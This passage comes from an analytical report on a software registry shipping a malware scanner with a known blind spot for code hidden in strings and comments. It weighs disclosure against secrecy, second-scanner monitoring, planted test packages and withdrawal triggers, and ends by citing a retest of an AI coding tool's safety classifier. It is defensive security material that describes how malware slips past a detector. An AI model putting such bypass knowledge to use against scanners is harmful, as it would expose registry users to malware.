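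When an acceptance expires, DefectDojo makes the flaw active again. Snyk's equivalent feature marks it "Not Fixed" (Pascoal, *Customize risk acceptance in Snyk API and Web*). Neither change affects the scanner itself, so the record needs an owner who will act on it and close it only when the fix is running. GitLab's similar rule for its federal service requires evidence that a patch is in production, not just scheduled.

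### What to publish and what to restrict

Warning users about the gap may also alert attackers, but evidence on ordinary software flaws suggests that most disclosures don't lead to known attacks. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published.

When attackers use a flaw, they often start early. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 884 flaws first seen in attacks in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day their CVE record appeared, up from 23.6% a year earlier. The average time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) now estimates the average at minus seven days for flaws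 that attackers used, which means that attacks on those flaws begin, on average, before a patch is available.

The trend is less clear than these averages suggest. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as its figures for 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck warns that evidence of exploitation often appears much later, so the latest count may rise.

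Attackers could therefore learn of the gap within the 42 days even if it isn't published, and they might not use it if it is. But the 1.4% figure probably understates the danger here, because it covers flaws in all kinds of software, many of which few attackers care about. Anyone who wants to put malware in this registry has a use for this gap, and using it may also take much less work than exploiting an ordinary flaw.

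The registry can compare what attackers learn from a warning with what users gain from it. Suppose a general warning raises q from 20% to 25%, and a detailed warning with working examples raises it to 60%.

| What the registry publishes | Malicious packages let in over 42 days | Cut in harm per package needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | None |
| A general warning | 58 | 16% |
| Full details | 124 | 61% |

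A general warning could plausibly achieve a 16% reduction. PyPI recommends "dependency cooldowns", settings that stop an installer from using very new packages. If the users who would suffer a quarter of the harm set a three-day cooldown and avoided 80% of that harm, total harm would fall by 20%. PyPI handled 92% of malware reports within 24 hours in 2025, so three days is often long enough once somebody has reported a package. Reporting takes longer if other people's scanners have the same gap. Cooldowns can also delay urgent security fixes, although some update tools make an exception for those.

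Full details would have to reduce the harm by 61%, and most users couldn't do much more with them than with the general warning. Researchers who scan the registry independently and operators of other registries with the same scanner can use the details, and the registry can share them privately with those two groups.

GitLab's documents offer a model for this division. GitLab publishes most of its approved policies and procedures, but under its *Controlled Document Procedure*, non-public data is kept in an internal version. GitLab also publishes its procedure for asking to leave a flaw unfixed, but keeps the requests in a private project.

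The public part of the documentation should say that the scanner can miss code in strings and comments, and that acceptance into the registry doesn't mean a package is safe. It should also explain what users can do, how to report a suspicious package, and when the registry expects a fix. The restricted part should contain the test samples, the exact wording of the crude rule, and the numbers that trigger a response.

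If the scanner's code is public, keeping the gap secret offers less protection, because attackers can read the code to find what it skips. When the registry installs the fix on its own servers, all its users benefit immediately. The registry can publish the details after checking that other registries with the same scanner have had time to update.

### Monitoring a gap the scanner cannot see

The scanner's alarms are a poor measure of attacks through the gap. If q rises from 20% to 60%, the number of malicious packages the scanner blocks falls from about 27 to 14 a week, which could look like a drop in attacks. The registry needs other evidence to tell how often attackers use the gap.

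A second scanner can check packages after the registry has accepted them. It can be slower than the first because nobody is waiting for the result, but it has to catch malware that the first one misses. When Guo and colleagues paired two detectors that used the same 140 features, the second added nothing because both missed nearly the same malware. Even a detector that works differently can be a poor addition. Adding Packj to GuardDog caught 665 more malicious packages but wrongly flagged 6,015 more harmless ones. The harmless packages in the test were popular ones, which tend to cause more false alarms.

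Suppose the second scanner finds half the gap attacks the first one misses. It would find about three a week if 20% of attackers use the gap and ten if 60% do. The registry could treat eight or more in one week as a warning. The chance of reaching that threshold in a given week is about 2% at the lower share and about 78% at the higher one.

When the proper fix is ready, the registry should run the new version on all 420,000 packages submitted during the 42 days. At GuardDog's speed of 2.55 seconds a package, ten machines would need about 30 hours. The rescan comes too late to stop the first downloads, but the registry can remove the packages and tell people to change any stolen passwords and keys. Similarly, when US federal agencies fix the most dangerous flaws, they must also check whether anyone has already broken in, CyberScoop reports.

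Random sampling for manual review is almost useless here, because only about one in 8,700 accepted packages is malicious. If reviewers read 20 randomly chosen accepted packages a day, they have about an 8% chance of finding a malicious one in 42 days. If they instead read 20 a day from the accepted packages that the crude rule would flag, they should find about three malicious ones in the same period.

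Even a targeted sample gives only a rough estimate of q. Three finds are consistent with about 4% to 54% of attackers using the gap. A registry that had replaced its reviewers with the scanner couldn't tell from this sample whether q was above or below 5.6%, the point at which the scanner becomes worse than the reviewers.

**Planted test cases.** Staff can test whether the scanner and the compensating controls perform as expected by submitting harmless packages that imitate the gap. They must make sure that users can never install these packages. Reviewers who miss 10% of such packages would miss six or more out of 20 only about 1% of the time, so that result would suggest their miss rate is higher than 10%. These tests don't measure how many attackers use the gap.

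PyPI received 13 reports about litellm, the first of them 79 minutes after the malicious upload, and quarantined the package 72 minutes after that first report. Quarantining a package immediately after a single credible report might have prevented roughly half the downloads, but it could also let one mistaken or malicious report take down a popular package. PyPI gives more weight to reports from trusted people, and enough of them trigger a quarantine automatically. That system removed a second compromised package, telnyx, but not until three hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

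Reports work best for popular packages, where someone is likely to notice a problem quickly. A lack of reports about an obscure package may only mean that nobody has looked.

### Conditions for shipping, blocking and withdrawing

The figures lead to different release decisions at different registries.

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| No check today, average harm below $2,600 | Release the scanner alone and keep the crude rule ready |
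| No check today, higher harm, enough reviewers | Release the scanner with the crude rule |
| No check today, higher harm, few reviewers | Release the scanner and apply the rule to widely used packages first |
| Reviewers read every package today | Run the scanner alongside them, and block the replacement until the fix works |

Each release should also require a signed record, a working second scan and someone to read user reports. But a registry with no check should arrange these quickly, because every day of delay lets in almost four malicious packages that the scanner would have stopped. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act may bar a company that sells the scanner in the EU from launching it with the gap, regardless of these figures.

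Blocking is also right if the release would remove another protection. For example, the registry might plan to stop accepting reports from outside researchers, or to label every accepted package "safe". As with model files, such a label can do more harm than good if many attackers have a reliable bypass.

Withdrawal needs a definition, because switching the scanner off would make matters worse for a registry with nothing to replace it. At a q of 60%, the scanner still stops 41% of attacks. For this registry, withdrawal should mean that it no longer relies on the scanner alone and switches on the crude rule. At $1,000 of harm per missed package, the full rule becomes worth its cost once about 52% of attackers use the gap, which is why a warning level that separates 20% from 60% is useful. The record could set these conditions:

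| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The second scanner finds eight gap attacks in a week | Switch on the crude rule for all packages within a day |
| Someone publishes a working bypass | Do the same without waiting for more attacks |
| A gap attack gets into a widely used package | Quarantine it, warn everyone who may have downloaded it, and hold new versions of similar packages for review |
| Reviewers miss six of 20 planted packages | Stop counting manual review as a compensating control until they pass a new test |
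| Day 42 arrives without a fix | End the acceptance and have the owner decide again with current figures |

The owner has to find the reviewers before the release, or the first two responses can't happen within a day. Similarly, a registry that replaces its reviewers must keep them available until the fix works, so that it can return to their checks if needed.

Before the owner closes the record, the fix also has to pass a test like Apollo's retest of the Claude Code classifier, with variants the developers haven't seen and attacks the old version caught.
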